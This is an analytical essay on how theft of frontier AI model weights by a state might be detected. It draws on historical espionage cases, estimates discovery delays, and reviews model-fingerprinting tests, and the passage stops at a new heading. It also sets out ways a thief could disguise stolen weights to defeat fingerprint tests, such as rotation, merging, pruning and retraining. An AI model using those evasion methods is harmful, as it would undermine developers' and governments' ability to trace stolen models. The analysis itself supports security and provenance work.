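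A rival can also find stolen data and be unable to tell who stole it. Parsons describes how American, British and Canadian agencies collected the data stolen by an intrusion system that they called INTOLERANT. The hackers had sorted it under headings such as Indian diplomats, the Indian Navy, Uighur activists and the Tibetan government in exile. The agencies believed that a state was behind the system but could not identify which one. A rival that found model weights on an unknown group's server could likewise be unable to tell who stole them.

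Spy services also steal from friendly services. In *Is there fifth party collection*, an exchange on an internal NSA question-and-answer site, an employee recalls that when the agency had almost no access to North Korea, it got into South Korea's hacking programme. South Korea had planted implants on North Korean officials' computers, and the NSA took the data from the exfiltration points. Some of those officials belonged to North Korea's own hacking programme, so the data could include what North Korea had stolen from others. This is fifth-party collection, in which one service steals from a second that is stealing from a third.

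South Korea is an American ally, so a thief state should count its friends among its possible rivals. Once its access through South Korea had proved useful, the NSA stepped up its own hacking of North Korea, because it did not want to depend on a service it did not trust. A rival that discovers stolen weights on a relay might likewise try to hack their final destination.

The practice is older than hacking. On the same page, someone recalls that a GCHQ station deciphered one country's internal security messages in the 1970s. They included messages that country had intercepted from a neighbour, some of which reported what the neighbour had learned by eavesdropping within its own borders.

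### Turla's raids on Iranian and Pakistani hackers

Outside the Snowden documents, the best-known example is Turla, a hacking group that Western governments and companies link to Russia. *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), an advisory that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) worked on with the NSA, describes one of Turla's raids. Turla put its own implants on systems that an Iranian group used to run its operations. It took files, lists of current victims, passwords for the group's servers, the code it needed to build the Iranian tools itself, and keylogger output that showed the Iranian operators at work.

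CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) cites a finding by the security company Symantec that the victims of Turla's operation were APT34, also known as OilRig. The NCSC judges that those behind the Iranian tools almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

Turla first tried the tools on computers that it had already infected, then on new ones. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor that it could use. The NCSC concludes from this that Turla did not know where all of the backdoors were, even though it had the Iranian group's passwords, code and keystrokes. A thief state may therefore get some protection from keeping its hackers from knowing where the weights are now.

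Investigators discovered the raid through the victims' computers, where Turla's servers had used an implant installed earlier from an address linked to Iranian hackers. If Turla had only copied files and left the victims alone, investigators would have had much less to find.

Turla also broke into the servers of a Pakistani group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156. Lumen, an American network operator, reported in December 2024 that Turla had got into one of the group's command servers in December 2022 and eventually into 33. Microsoft dates the first break-in to November 2022. Turla used this access to install malware on Afghan government networks. Securitricks' *Snowblind* (2024), a short summary of Lumen's findings, says Turla may also have taken data from the Pakistani operators' workstations.

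Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) counts at least six other groups whose tools or servers Turla used over seven years. Lumen counts only four cases since 2019, perhaps because it leaves out some of the borrowed tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* mentions, for example, that Turla reused the Andromeda malware in 2022. Turla also targeted servers where other hackers had left stolen data, to take it for itself. A thief state that left model weights on a relay could easily lose them this way.

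All this is the practice of one group, Turla, and Microsoft calls the method "somewhat unusual" for hackers in general. Turla's record is evidence of what a determined service can do over many years, but it doesn't establish that every service does the same.

Overlaps between groups can also come from cooperation rather than theft. In September 2025 the security company ESET reported a case involving two Russian groups, in which Gamaredon's tools had restarted or installed Turla's malware on computers in Ukraine. ESET thought the two were probably cooperating, since it links both to Russia's security service, the FSB.

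Private individuals have also reached a state hacker's working computer. In August 2025, two hackers who called themselves Saber and cyb0rg wrote in the hacker magazine *Phrack* that they had broken into the workstation and a rented server of an operator from Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. They released almost nine gigabytes of files, including material from South Korean government systems. Some researchers have since argued that the operator was Chinese.

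### Hacking tools that changed hands

The NSA has probably lost tools too. In May 2019, Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group usually linked to China, had by March 2016 used versions of tools from the Equation Group, which researchers widely believe is part of the NSA. Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had captured the tools in network traffic during an attack and rebuilt them. It considered a badly secured Equation Group server or a leak by an insider less likely.

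In February 2021, the Israeli security company Check Point described a similar case. APT31, another group linked to China, had a Windows exploit that Check Point named Jian. The company concluded that APT31 had copied it in 2014 from an Equation Group exploit and used it from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017. Check Point could not tell how APT31 got the original. The group might have captured it during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target, in a third country's network that APT31 was watching, or on the Equation Group's own servers.

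Both companies could make the match only because someone had published the originals. Otherwise, Buckeye's tools and Jian might have passed for Chinese work. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing Equation Group tools in August 2016, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. In 2017 other attackers used one of the published exploits in two destructive malware outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya, which the US government attributed to North Korea and Russia respectively.

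These cases show that even one of the most capable services can lose its best tools. But a hacking tool has to reach the victim's computer to work, so each use risks handing it to the target or to anyone watching the network. Weights are far larger than exploits, and they can stay in the data centre while people use them, with only the answers leaving. A rival could still capture what the model produces in the same way, such as an exploit it has written, without needing the weights.

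### Selling a stolen secret on

The clearest case of onward leakage is the spread of uranium centrifuge technology by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, which didn't involve hacking. In the 1970s, Khan worked for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment work for the country's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received plans for a warhead, apparently of Chinese origin.

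The network collapsed after Western agencies, which had sources inside it, stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the following year and said he had acted without his government's approval. He later took this back, and many historians doubt that he could have shipped so much without help from officials. To the extent that the state approved the sales, they were its policy. Either way, the technology went from the original owner to the thief state and on to others without a rival having to break in.

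Guards and air gaps would not have stopped Khan, because he ran the programme they protected. A thief state faces the same problem with the people in charge of its model. They can order a copy and give a plausible reason for it, which a junior engineer recruited as an informant could not do.

Weights would also be easier to sell than centrifuges. Khan's customers needed factories, special materials and years of advice, and Libya never got its plant working. A buyer of weights needs a few servers and some software. Towards the end, part of Khan's stock was also digital. Swiss investigators found electronic plans for a compact warhead on the computers of a family that had worked with him. Switzerland destroyed the files it had, but could not rule out other copies.

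### How much can these cases tell?

| Who took from whom | What they got | Where they got it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA from Chinese hackers, 2009 to 2011 | Instructions, and documents from the UN | Command server | Snowden's documents |
| NSA from BYZANTINE CANDOR, by 2010 | Future targets, source code, personal details | The group's machines, including one linked to the team leader | Snowden's documents |
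| NSA from South Korea, date unknown | Data from North Korean officials | Points where the stolen data came out | Snowden's documents |
| Turla from Iranian hackers, about 2017 | Keystrokes, passwords, victim lists, tool code | Operational systems and command servers | Symantec; British and American advisory |
| Turla from Pakistani hackers, 2022 to 2024 | Access to victims, perhaps operators' data | 33 command servers, perhaps workstations | Microsoft and Lumen |
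| Two private hackers from Kimsuky, 2025 | Almost nine gigabytes of files | Workstation and rented server | The hackers' own article |
| Buckeye from the Equation Group, by 2016 | Attack tools | Probably network traffic | Symantec |
| APT31 from the Equation Group, 2014 | A Windows exploit | Unknown | Check Point |
| Shadow Brokers from the Equation Group, by 2016 | A large set of tools | Unknown | The group's own releases |
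| Khan's network from Pakistan's programme, to 2003 | Centrifuge and warhead technology | Inside the programme | Intercepted ship and informants |

None of the intruders in the table is known to have copied a very large file from a guarded computer cluster. They got into command servers, which are connected to the internet by design, or into the machines of people who use such servers every day. Services also try to get further. An NSA slide (2015) reading "Steal their tools, tradecraft, targets" shows the adversary's home network as well as its servers abroad. Dutch spies got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear, and Israeli spies got into Kaspersky's. But both targets were offices full of connected computers, unlike an isolated room with two servers and a few dozen staff.

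The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Everything in it about the NSA's own raids comes from one leak, Snowden's, whose documents are now more than a decade old. China and Russia have had no comparable leak, so their services may have done as much or more. Passive collection hardly appears outside Snowden's documents because outsiders can't see it.

Even active collection tends to be hard to attribute. Kaspersky's researchers obtained a copy of the main server of a group called NetTraveler and found a crude backdoor that the group had no reason to install. In March 2014 they noticed that someone had briefly added an invisible image to the control panel of another group, Crouching Yeti, probably to identify its members as they logged in. The image led to an address in China, which Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think was a false trail. They could not say who was behind either intrusion.

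Nobody counts failed attempts, so ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000, and the table cannot give the chance that a particular thief would lose a particular file. Counting the hidden successes would raise the estimated chance and counting the hidden failures would lower it, but nothing public shows which are more numerous. The victims may not be typical either. A service that can steal from a frontier developer is probably more careful than the Pakistani group was, though the Equation Group's losses are a reason not to rely on that.

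We can conclude fairly confidently from these cases that if the thief state's hackers bring the weights home through ordinary command servers, there is a real chance that another service is already on those servers. If the weights are well encrypted, that service could at most suspect the theft. The hackers' own computers can reveal the theft long after the transfer has ended. The hacking cases provide very little evidence about the data centre. Khan's sales and the leak that revealed the NSA's raids are better evidence there, since Snowden carried the leaked documents out of one of the most closely guarded networks in the world, and both he and Khan already had access to what they took.

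## How have thefts come to light from inside the thief state?

Victims of espionage have sometimes learned what they lost because a foreign intelligence service was reading the thief's files, or because someone on the thief's side handed over documents. In several known cases, the people who obtained the evidence were looking for something else or were given it.

### Dutch hackers inside Cozy Bear

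In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of a university building beside Red Square in Moscow, where the Russian group Cozy Bear worked. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* attributes the success partly to luck. The AIVD had come across a clue to the group's whereabouts, while British, Israeli and American specialists had been hunting the group for years.

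The Dutch also took over a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' room. About ten people usually worked in the room. The AIVD compared pictures of everyone who entered against photos of known Russian spies, and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group.

That November, the Dutch saw the group get into the unclassified network of the US State Department. The AIVD and its military counterpart told the NSA's liaison officer at the American embassy in The Hague, who alerted the other US agencies. For 24 hours, the Russians kept trying to reach their malware through command servers, and the Americans kept cutting them off, using server locations supplied by the Dutch. The NSA opened a direct line to the AIVD's headquarters to save time.

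The Americans removed the Russian hackers from the State Department's network, but the group had already used its access to trick a White House employee into giving up a password. That password let the hackers into servers holding President Obama's email. The Dutch warned of this too, in November or December, according to DutchNews' *Dutch security service hackers monitored Russian interference in US* (2018).

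The State Department's defenders learned of the break-in while it was happening because the Dutch were already in Cozy Bear's network when it began. The next warning was less effective. In July 2015, the AIVD watched the group enter the Democratic Party's network and copy thousands of emails and documents, but De Volkskrant writes that the United States took months to grasp what this meant. The FBI telephoned the party in September, but the technician who took the call doubted that the caller was from the FBI, and the party didn't bring in outside investigators until the following spring.

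A developer might learn of a theft in the same indirect way. An allied service would normally warn the American government, which would have to decide whether to tell the company, and the company would have to believe the warning.

The Dutch received knowledge, technology and intelligence in return. One source thought it highly likely that this included what the NSA had learned by hacking the phones of senior Russian intelligence officers in late 2015. But American officials, who wanted to prove that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, told reporters about the access of a "western ally". This angered the Dutch services and made them more cautious about sharing. By the time the story came out in January 2018, the Dutch had lost their access, which had lasted one to two and a half years. De Volkskrant does not blame the leaks for the loss, and notes that a new firewall can be enough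 to shut an intruder out.

The story relies on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, and the Dutch interior minister would not discuss it, AP reported. But Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, had said publicly in March 2017 that his agency could see the attackers changing their methods during the State Department fight.

### American hacking tools at Kaspersky

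Israel found NSA material in the network of Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company it had broken into in 2014. The Israeli hackers seemed mainly interested in Kaspersky's research on government hackers, according to *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times report reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. They also found evidence that Russian government hackers were using Kaspersky's software, which can read every file on a machine, to search customers' computers for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documents as proof.

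The Los Angeles Times' *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that in 2015 Israel saw hacking tools on Kaspersky's network that could only have come from the NSA. The agency traced them to an employee in its own hacking division who had Kaspersky's software on his home computer, and concluded that the Russian government had the tools. The public does not know how Russia got them. Its hackers may have exploited the software, or Russian agencies may have read the company's data as it crossed Russian internet lines, which the state can monitor.

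Kaspersky Lab gives a different account in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. The report says the company's software found 37 files linked to the Equation Group on a home computer in the Baltimore area. The software automatically sent such files to the company for analysis. One was a compressed archive that also contained source code and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, who had the archive deleted. Kaspersky says the incident took place between September and November 2014, and it found no sign that the material had left its network.

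The company also found that the computer's owner had installed a backdoored pirated copy of Microsoft Office, apparently after switching off the antivirus software. Someone had registered the backdoor's command server under a Chinese name. Others may therefore have obtained the NSA's tools through the backdoor, without any involvement by Kaspersky.

Kaspersky has an obvious interest in this version, and nobody can inspect the archive because the company has deleted it. But its account raises a problem for any onlooker, who could misread what they see. In 2015, a Kaspersky analyst wrote a search pattern that included the words "secret" and "pass" to catch malware that looked for files with such names. The company suggests that a spy watching the analyst's screen might have taken this as proof that Kaspersky itself was searching for secrets. Israel could likewise have been right about the stolen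 tools but wrong about the company's part in the theft.

By Kaspersky's dates, the NSA learned of its loss at least a few months after the files left the employee's computer. The delay may have been about a year and a half, since the Wall Street Journal put the discovery in spring 2016. Press reports identify the employee as Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking division, who was sentenced to 66 months in prison in 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, the NSA had to abandon "important initiatives" because Pho had kept secret material at home. The department does not mention Kaspersky.

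Israel's warning may not have led the NSA to Pho. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* reports that the agency caught him in a search that followed the Shadow Brokers' releases, which began in August 2016. But according to his plea agreement, he kept the material only until March 2015, which better fits an earlier discovery.

The public response came in September 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky's products. The order relied heavily on Israel's intelligence, but the department publicly cited only general risks, such as antivirus software's broad access to files. Anonymous officials revealed Israel's role the next month.

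By then Israel had lost its access. A Kaspersky engineer testing a new detection tool had noticed the intruders in mid-2015, and the company published a report on them that June. The newspapers don't give the month of Israel's warning, so we cannot tell whether Israel risked its access by giving the warning or had already lost it.

### The KGB officer who judged the loot

The United States took about eleven years to learn the scale of the Soviet Union's theft of Western technology. In 1970, the KGB set up Directorate T to collect scientific and technical secrets. Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets*, recalls how he and a few other American officials became suspicious. A Soviet visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples, and about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. When Weiss and his colleagues asked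 the intelligence agencies to investigate, the agencies replied that there was no evidence, no interest and no source.

Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer, volunteered as a source for French intelligence, which codenamed him "Farewell". His job was to evaluate what Directorate T collected, so he could see the whole programme. From the spring of 1981, he gave the French some 4,000 pages of documents, including the names of more than 200 KGB officers in the West and reports on what the directorate had obtained and what it still wanted.

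Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, explains that Vetrov approached France's domestic security service, the DST, because he believed the KGB had penetrated the French foreign intelligence service. The DST was poorly equipped to work in Moscow, so it turned to the CIA, which supplied a disguised camera and helped watch for the KGB. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, within a few months of the first delivery.

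Vetrov's documents showed that the KGB had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection targets. American officials considered expelling its officers, but in January 1982 Weiss suggested first using the list of what the Soviets wanted. The CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon then arranged for the KGB to obtain altered products that would look genuine but fail later. According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss thought the scheme would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then have to doubt everything they had stolen.

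Weiss was describing the success of his own idea, and historians dispute a later story that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. The expulsions are better established. NATO governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says this caused the directorate's operations in Europe to collapse.

A developer that learned of a theft in progress might try the same trick and let the thief take altered weights. The thief state could easily test for crude damage, but a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find. If the thief state discovered the trick, it would also have reason to doubt any genuine weights it had stolen earlier. The developer could not use this trick if the warning came after the thief had left with a good copy.

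Vetrov was not one of the thieves, but he read the reports, so he could expose the thefts without carrying off a turbine or a computer. A state that steals weights will also have officials who evaluate the model, decide which ministries get it and justify its cost, and their papers could reveal the theft as clearly as the weights file itself.

### A Chinese document with an unknown purpose

In 1995, a Chinese citizen approached the CIA at an office outside China and handed over a pile of documents. One of them, stamped "Secret" by the Chinese government, contained design information on the W-88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead, and technical details of about half a dozen other warheads. Until then, US officials had been arguing about whether Chinese nuclear tests showed the use of stolen American designs. This account comes from the overview of Congress's 1999 Cox Report, reprinted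 by the Arms Control Association as *Cox Report Overview*.

The document dated from 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*, so China had held the data for about seven years, perhaps longer, before the United States found out.

By mid-1996, the CIA had decided that the visitor was working for Chinese intelligence, but it still believed the warhead data were genuine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* describes the American view that China had deliberately revealed some of its stolen knowledge, for a reason known only to its top officials. The scholar Hui Zhang, cited in the online encyclopedia article *Cox Report*, wrote in 2025 that the visitor's intentions had never been explained.

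China may have wanted to impress the Americans with its progress. Or it may have used real secrets to win trust for a false informant, and misjudged how much the Americans would learn from them. The CIA could also have been wrong about the visitor. But if it was right, China itself revealed the theft to the United States. A state with stolen weights might do the same, for instance to show an enemy how capable its AI is.

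The document did little to help investigators find the source of the leak. Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that half a dozen classified manuals contained similar details and had circulated widely in the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the armed services. Investigators nonetheless concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. Prosecutors never charged him with giving the W-88 data to China.

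The Americans also disagreed about how much China had obtained. According to the Arms Control Association, John Spratt, a Democrat on the congressional committee, pointed out that it had no evidence of stolen blueprints or detailed engineering specifications. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) objected that the committee had heard only three witnesses on the security of nuclear weapons.

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), which summarised a review by several agencies, was more cautious than the committee. It concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons programme. But China had also learned from publications, scientific contacts and its own research, and the reviewers could not tell how much each had contributed. Four years after the United States got the document, they also did not know whether China had passed the American data to other countries.

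The news also spread slowly within the American government. *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, a chapter of the Cox Report, says that the deputy national security adviser received a briefing in April 1996. The president did not get one until early 1998, and the Energy Department adopted a new security plan late that year.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb programme is the best counterexample. It employed several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners, in mines, laboratories and closed towns, yet the United States misjudged its progress. It also had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design.

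The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July, the CIA had put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. It repeated these estimates on 20 September, more than two weeks after an American weather plane picked up fallout from the test. President Truman announced the explosion three days later.

American officials knew that the Soviets had spied on atomic research. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with papers that exposed atomic spies. By the end of 1946, American codebreakers had read part of a wartime Soviet cable that listed scientists working on the bomb. Western agencies also knew that the Soviets were mining uranium in East Germany. But they had no source inside the weapons programme who could tell them how far it had got, so their estimates depended on assumptions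 about how quickly the Soviet Union could obtain uranium and build the necessary plants.

The codebreakers' work, later known as Venona, was so secret that the CIA didn't become a full partner in it until the early 1950s. The people estimating when the Soviet Union would have a bomb therefore lacked some of the evidence their own government held. Venona led investigators to Fuchs, but only around the time of the Soviet test, more than four years after he had given away the design.

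A hidden AI programme would be hard to find from its size alone. The smallest useful installation for stolen weights is two servers in a room, and even a large one would look much like a data centre for a state's own models. When the Soviets tested their bomb, fallout drifted across the Pacific and exposed it, but a model on a closed network produces no comparable evidence.

The comparison has limits, because a modern intelligence service would have many more ways to look. In 1949 there were no spy satellites or foreign computers to hack, and the West had very few agents in the Soviet Union. But a modern service would still need to look in the right place and recognise what it found.

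### Tell, keep quiet or copy

An onlooker that finds stolen weights can tell the developer or its government, keep quiet to protect its access, or copy the weights. It could also copy the file and then do either of the other two. Suppose that its access to the thief state's network is worth *V* in future intelligence, and that a warning has a chance *q* of ending that access. If the benefit of warning the victim is *B*, the onlooker should do so when

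B > q × V

For the Dutch in November 2014, *B* was high because they could help their most important ally stop an ongoing attack, and the Americans had plenty of intelligence to offer in return. *V* was also high, since few services had ever got so far into a Russian hacking group. The Dutch could only guess at *q*. The Americans cut off each new server so quickly that the Russians might have wondered how they knew where to look. American officials later increased the risk by talking to the press, and the Dutch could not stop them.

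With stolen weights, *B* probably falls once the theft is complete. A warning during the transfer might let the developer interrupt it. A warning a month later would help the developer fix the vulnerability, protect its next model and prepare for the thief state's new capability, but it would not recover the weights. The NSA could abandon the tools that Pho took home, so that whoever had them gained less, but a developer that withdrew its model would deprive its own customers of it while the thief's copy kept working.

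The onlooker has less reason to hurry in such a case, and can wait until its access is less valuable or already lost. Israel did this if it spoke up only after Kaspersky had found the Israeli hackers.

A victim can reduce *q* by finding its own evidence. If an ally tells a developer roughly when its weights were stolen, the company's staff can search their records for a large transfer and announce that they found it themselves, without mentioning the ally. This works less well if the records no longer exist, or if the victim's government wants to accuse the thief publicly and has to show how it knows.

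Human sources risk more than hackers do. Weiss writes that Soviet investigators uncovered Vetrov's spying after he killed a fellow KGB officer in early 1982, and that Vetrov was executed in 1983. Other accounts say that he was executed in 1985 and that the KGB learned of his spying from the French. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and French officials reportedly justified the expulsions by showing a Soviet diplomat one of the documents Vetrov had supplied. If that is true, France's use of his information helped expose him.

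Allies are more likely to give a warning, but they have their own motives. Mitterrand had just brought Communists into his government, which worried Washington, and sharing Vetrov's documents was a good way to show that France was still loyal. But Weiss writes that Mitterrand came to believe, wrongly, that the CIA had planted Vetrov to test whether France would share the material, and that he fired the head of the French service over it in 1985.

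An ally without a frontier model might also want the weights. It could copy them, warn the United States about the theft and never mention its own copy. The developer would have no obvious way to check whether the ally had kept one. The NSA took data that South Korea's hackers had collected from North Korea, and an ally could do something similar with American weights.

An intelligence service that rivals both the thief and the victim has little reason to warn anyone. If Russian spies found an American model in a Chinese data centre, they would gain more by copying it or watching what China did with it than by warning the US. They might leak the discovery anonymously to make trouble between the two countries, but they could lose their access by doing so. Some services are publicly known to have exploited other hackers' break-ins. Turla took over victims from other hackers, and the NSA wrote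 reports from documents that Chinese hackers had stolen from the UN. I know of no sign that the NSA warned the UN.

Copying the weights is also the riskiest choice for an onlooker that wants to stay hidden. A screenshot that proves the theft might be 300 kilobytes. A file the size of Kimi K3 is about five million times as large, and moving it could alert the thief state's administrators. A careful service might therefore take the screenshot first and copy the weights only when it was about to lose access anyway.

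Even the developer's own government may keep a theft secret. The FBI learned from the Venona cables that Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union, but it never brought charges, partly because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. By then Soviet agents had already told Moscow about Venona, so the secrecy protected less than the Americans hoped. An American agency that found stolen weights in a foreign network could likewise keep the discovery from the developer, especially if it feared that the company's staff would talk.

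Warnings are probably less common than the known cases suggest. Those cases became public because somebody told the victim and somebody later told the press or wrote a memoir. An onlooker that kept quiet, or copied what it found, would leave no such record.

### Would Washington know within a month?

Dean assumes that the US government would find out about a Chinese theft of frontier weights within a month, but gives no argument for that figure. The assumption matters to the AI 2027 scenario because the discovery helps persuade the government to step in and protect the leading American company. In the scenario's main story, the first warning comes from the company, where an AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer. The company's leaders then tell the White House.

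The past cases, most of which depended on a view into the thief's side, were usually much slower:

| What the thief got | How the victim learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the State Department's network, 2014 | Dutch hackers in the thief's network | Hours or days |
| Democratic Party emails, 2015 | The same Dutch hackers, then the FBI | Two months before the FBI called the party |
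| NSA tools, 2014 | Israeli hackers at Kaspersky | A few months to a year and a half |
| W-70 warhead design, late 1970s | Not public | Several months |
| Plutonium bomb design, 1945 | Decoded Soviet cables | Four years |
| W-88 warhead data, by 1988 | Document from a Chinese visitor | At least seven years |
| Western technology, from 1970 | Documents from a KGB officer | Up to eleven years |

Only the State Department learned within a month, and the Dutch had been inside Cozy Bear's network before that attack began. The list also leaves out undiscovered thefts, so the typical delay is probably longer than in these cases. But the slowest cases come from a time when a spy could photograph papers without leaving any record. Stealing a terabyte of weights from a modern data centre gives the victim more to notice.

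Companies often find intruders quickly. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. But this figure includes ransomware attacks, in which the criminals announce themselves to demand money, whereas a state that steals weights wants to stay hidden.

The SVR's record shows how much sooner a break-in can be discovered when a foreign service is watching the hackers. In 2014, with the Dutch watching, the Americans learned of the State Department break-in almost at once. In 2020, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network software, a campaign that the US government formally blamed on the SVR in April 2021. They had access to American agencies and companies for about nine months before the security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered them. If any foreign service saw that campaign from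 the Russian side, it either gave no warning or gave one that did not stop the campaign.

Another part of Dean's forecast gives some support to the one-month assumption. He expects the last American informant among the Chinese company's privileged staff to lose access in May 2027, a few months after the theft. That person might well hear that a new model had arrived from America. It is less certain that the news would reach Washington within a month. An informant under close surveillance may have to wait weeks for a safe chance to report, and may be caught first. Between 2010 and 2012, the Chinese authorities killed or jailed more than a dozen of the CIA's informants.

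A source inside the thief state may add much less to the chance of discovering a theft than the company's own monitoring does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company has a 40 per cent chance of noticing the theft within a month. If it doesn't notice, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States has a well-placed source in China, and a 30 per cent chance that this source finds out and reports in time. The total chance of discovery is then 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 49 per cent, and the source accounts for only nine percentage points of it. An equally well-placed source working for an allied service would add less, because the ally might not pass on what it learned.

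Discovery within a month is therefore plausible if the developer monitors its own network well, or if a friendly intelligence service already has access to the right part of the thief state's network. Otherwise, past cases suggest it would take many months or years. Word may also take a long time to get from the first official who hears of the theft to someone who can act on it. The CIA had the W-88 document in 1995, but the president was not told until early 1998.

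## How could anyone show that a model is the stolen one?

When the CIA got the Chinese document on the W-88, American experts could read it and compare it with the real design. A person can't identify a model by reading its weights, and a thief can rename the file, shrink the model or train it further. To show where the model came from, someone has to match it to the developer's model using a measurable trait, which researchers call a model fingerprint. Most of these researchers want to protect companies' copyright, but their tests should also work on a model in a foreign data centre if the tester can get the access each test needs.

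### Comparing the files

The simplest test compares hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters, and the chance that two given files share one by accident is about 1 in 10^77. The developer can safely share the hash of its weights, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so the test fails if someone retrains the model, rounds its weights to fewer bits or just saves it in another format.

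A hash could still expose a careful thief. If the hackers hash the weights to check that they arrived intact, and the hash ends up in a log, an onlooker needs to copy only that line of text for the developer to recognise its file.

When the thief has altered the file, a tester can compare the numbers statistically. Later training usually moves each weight only a little, so a copy stays much closer to the original than a separately trained model would be. A thief can also shuffle the columns of the model's tables without affecting its answers, as long as the shuffle is consistent throughout the model. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, describes a test that allows for this and runs on a personal computer within an hour:

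1. Take the embedding table from each model. This table has one row of numbers for every token the model knows. Keep only the tokens that both models have.
2. Calculate the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other.
3. Find the shuffle of the columns that comes closest to this rotation.
4. Give the match a score, *c*. Identical tables score *n*, the number of columns, while unrelated tables score far less.

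The chance that unrelated models would reach a score of *c* is roughly at most

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor *n*! is the number of possible shuffles. It is needed because the test keeps the best shuffle, and choosing the best raises the score that luck alone can produce.

Zhang's test matched Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, with a much smaller one that Meta had cut from it, and later work on the method identified which 16 layers Meta had kept. The test found no match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have similar designs. Zhang also trained four small models, combining two sets of random starting weights with two sets of data. Models with the same starting weights matched even when their data differed, but models that shared only data did not. *SeedPrints* likewise finds that the random starting weights leave a trace that lasts through training. A match is therefore good evidence of copying,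 since a rival that trained its own model on the same websites would have started from different random weights.

Other weight tests have very low reported error rates. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) sorted 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models without a mistake. According to the preprint (*AWM*, 2025), some of the related models had been trained further on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, and others had lost parts of their weights through pruning. Even with no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

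Merging, which averages the weights of two models, can hide a small contribution from one of them. *SELF* (2025) tested 65 models and recognised 97.9 per cent of the related ones at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its main failure was a model with only a small share of its weights from the source. To hide its copy this way, a thief state would have to give up most of the weights it stole.

The thief state might disguise the model better with a general rotation, which changes nearly every number in the tables but leaves the model's answers the same. Zhang acknowledges that the basic score can miss this. The test in *SELF* is harder to evade because it uses singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs and don't change under rotation. Zhang also suspects that further training in unusually large steps could defeat the embedding test, but did not try it.

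Some testers compare what happens inside the models as they run. They feed both models the same texts and record the intermediate values, known as activations, in two tables, *X* and *Y*. A common measure of similarity, for values centred on zero, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. REEF, an earlier test built on this measure, copes with changes in a model's size, but independently trained models can also develop similar activations. Zhang got scores above 0.8 for some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which are unrelated, and *FNF* (2026) also reports high scores for unrelated models. In *SELF*'s comparison, REEF caught only 62.7 per cent of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It also requires running the suspect model, which an intruder could hardly do unnoticed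 on someone else's accelerators.

### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

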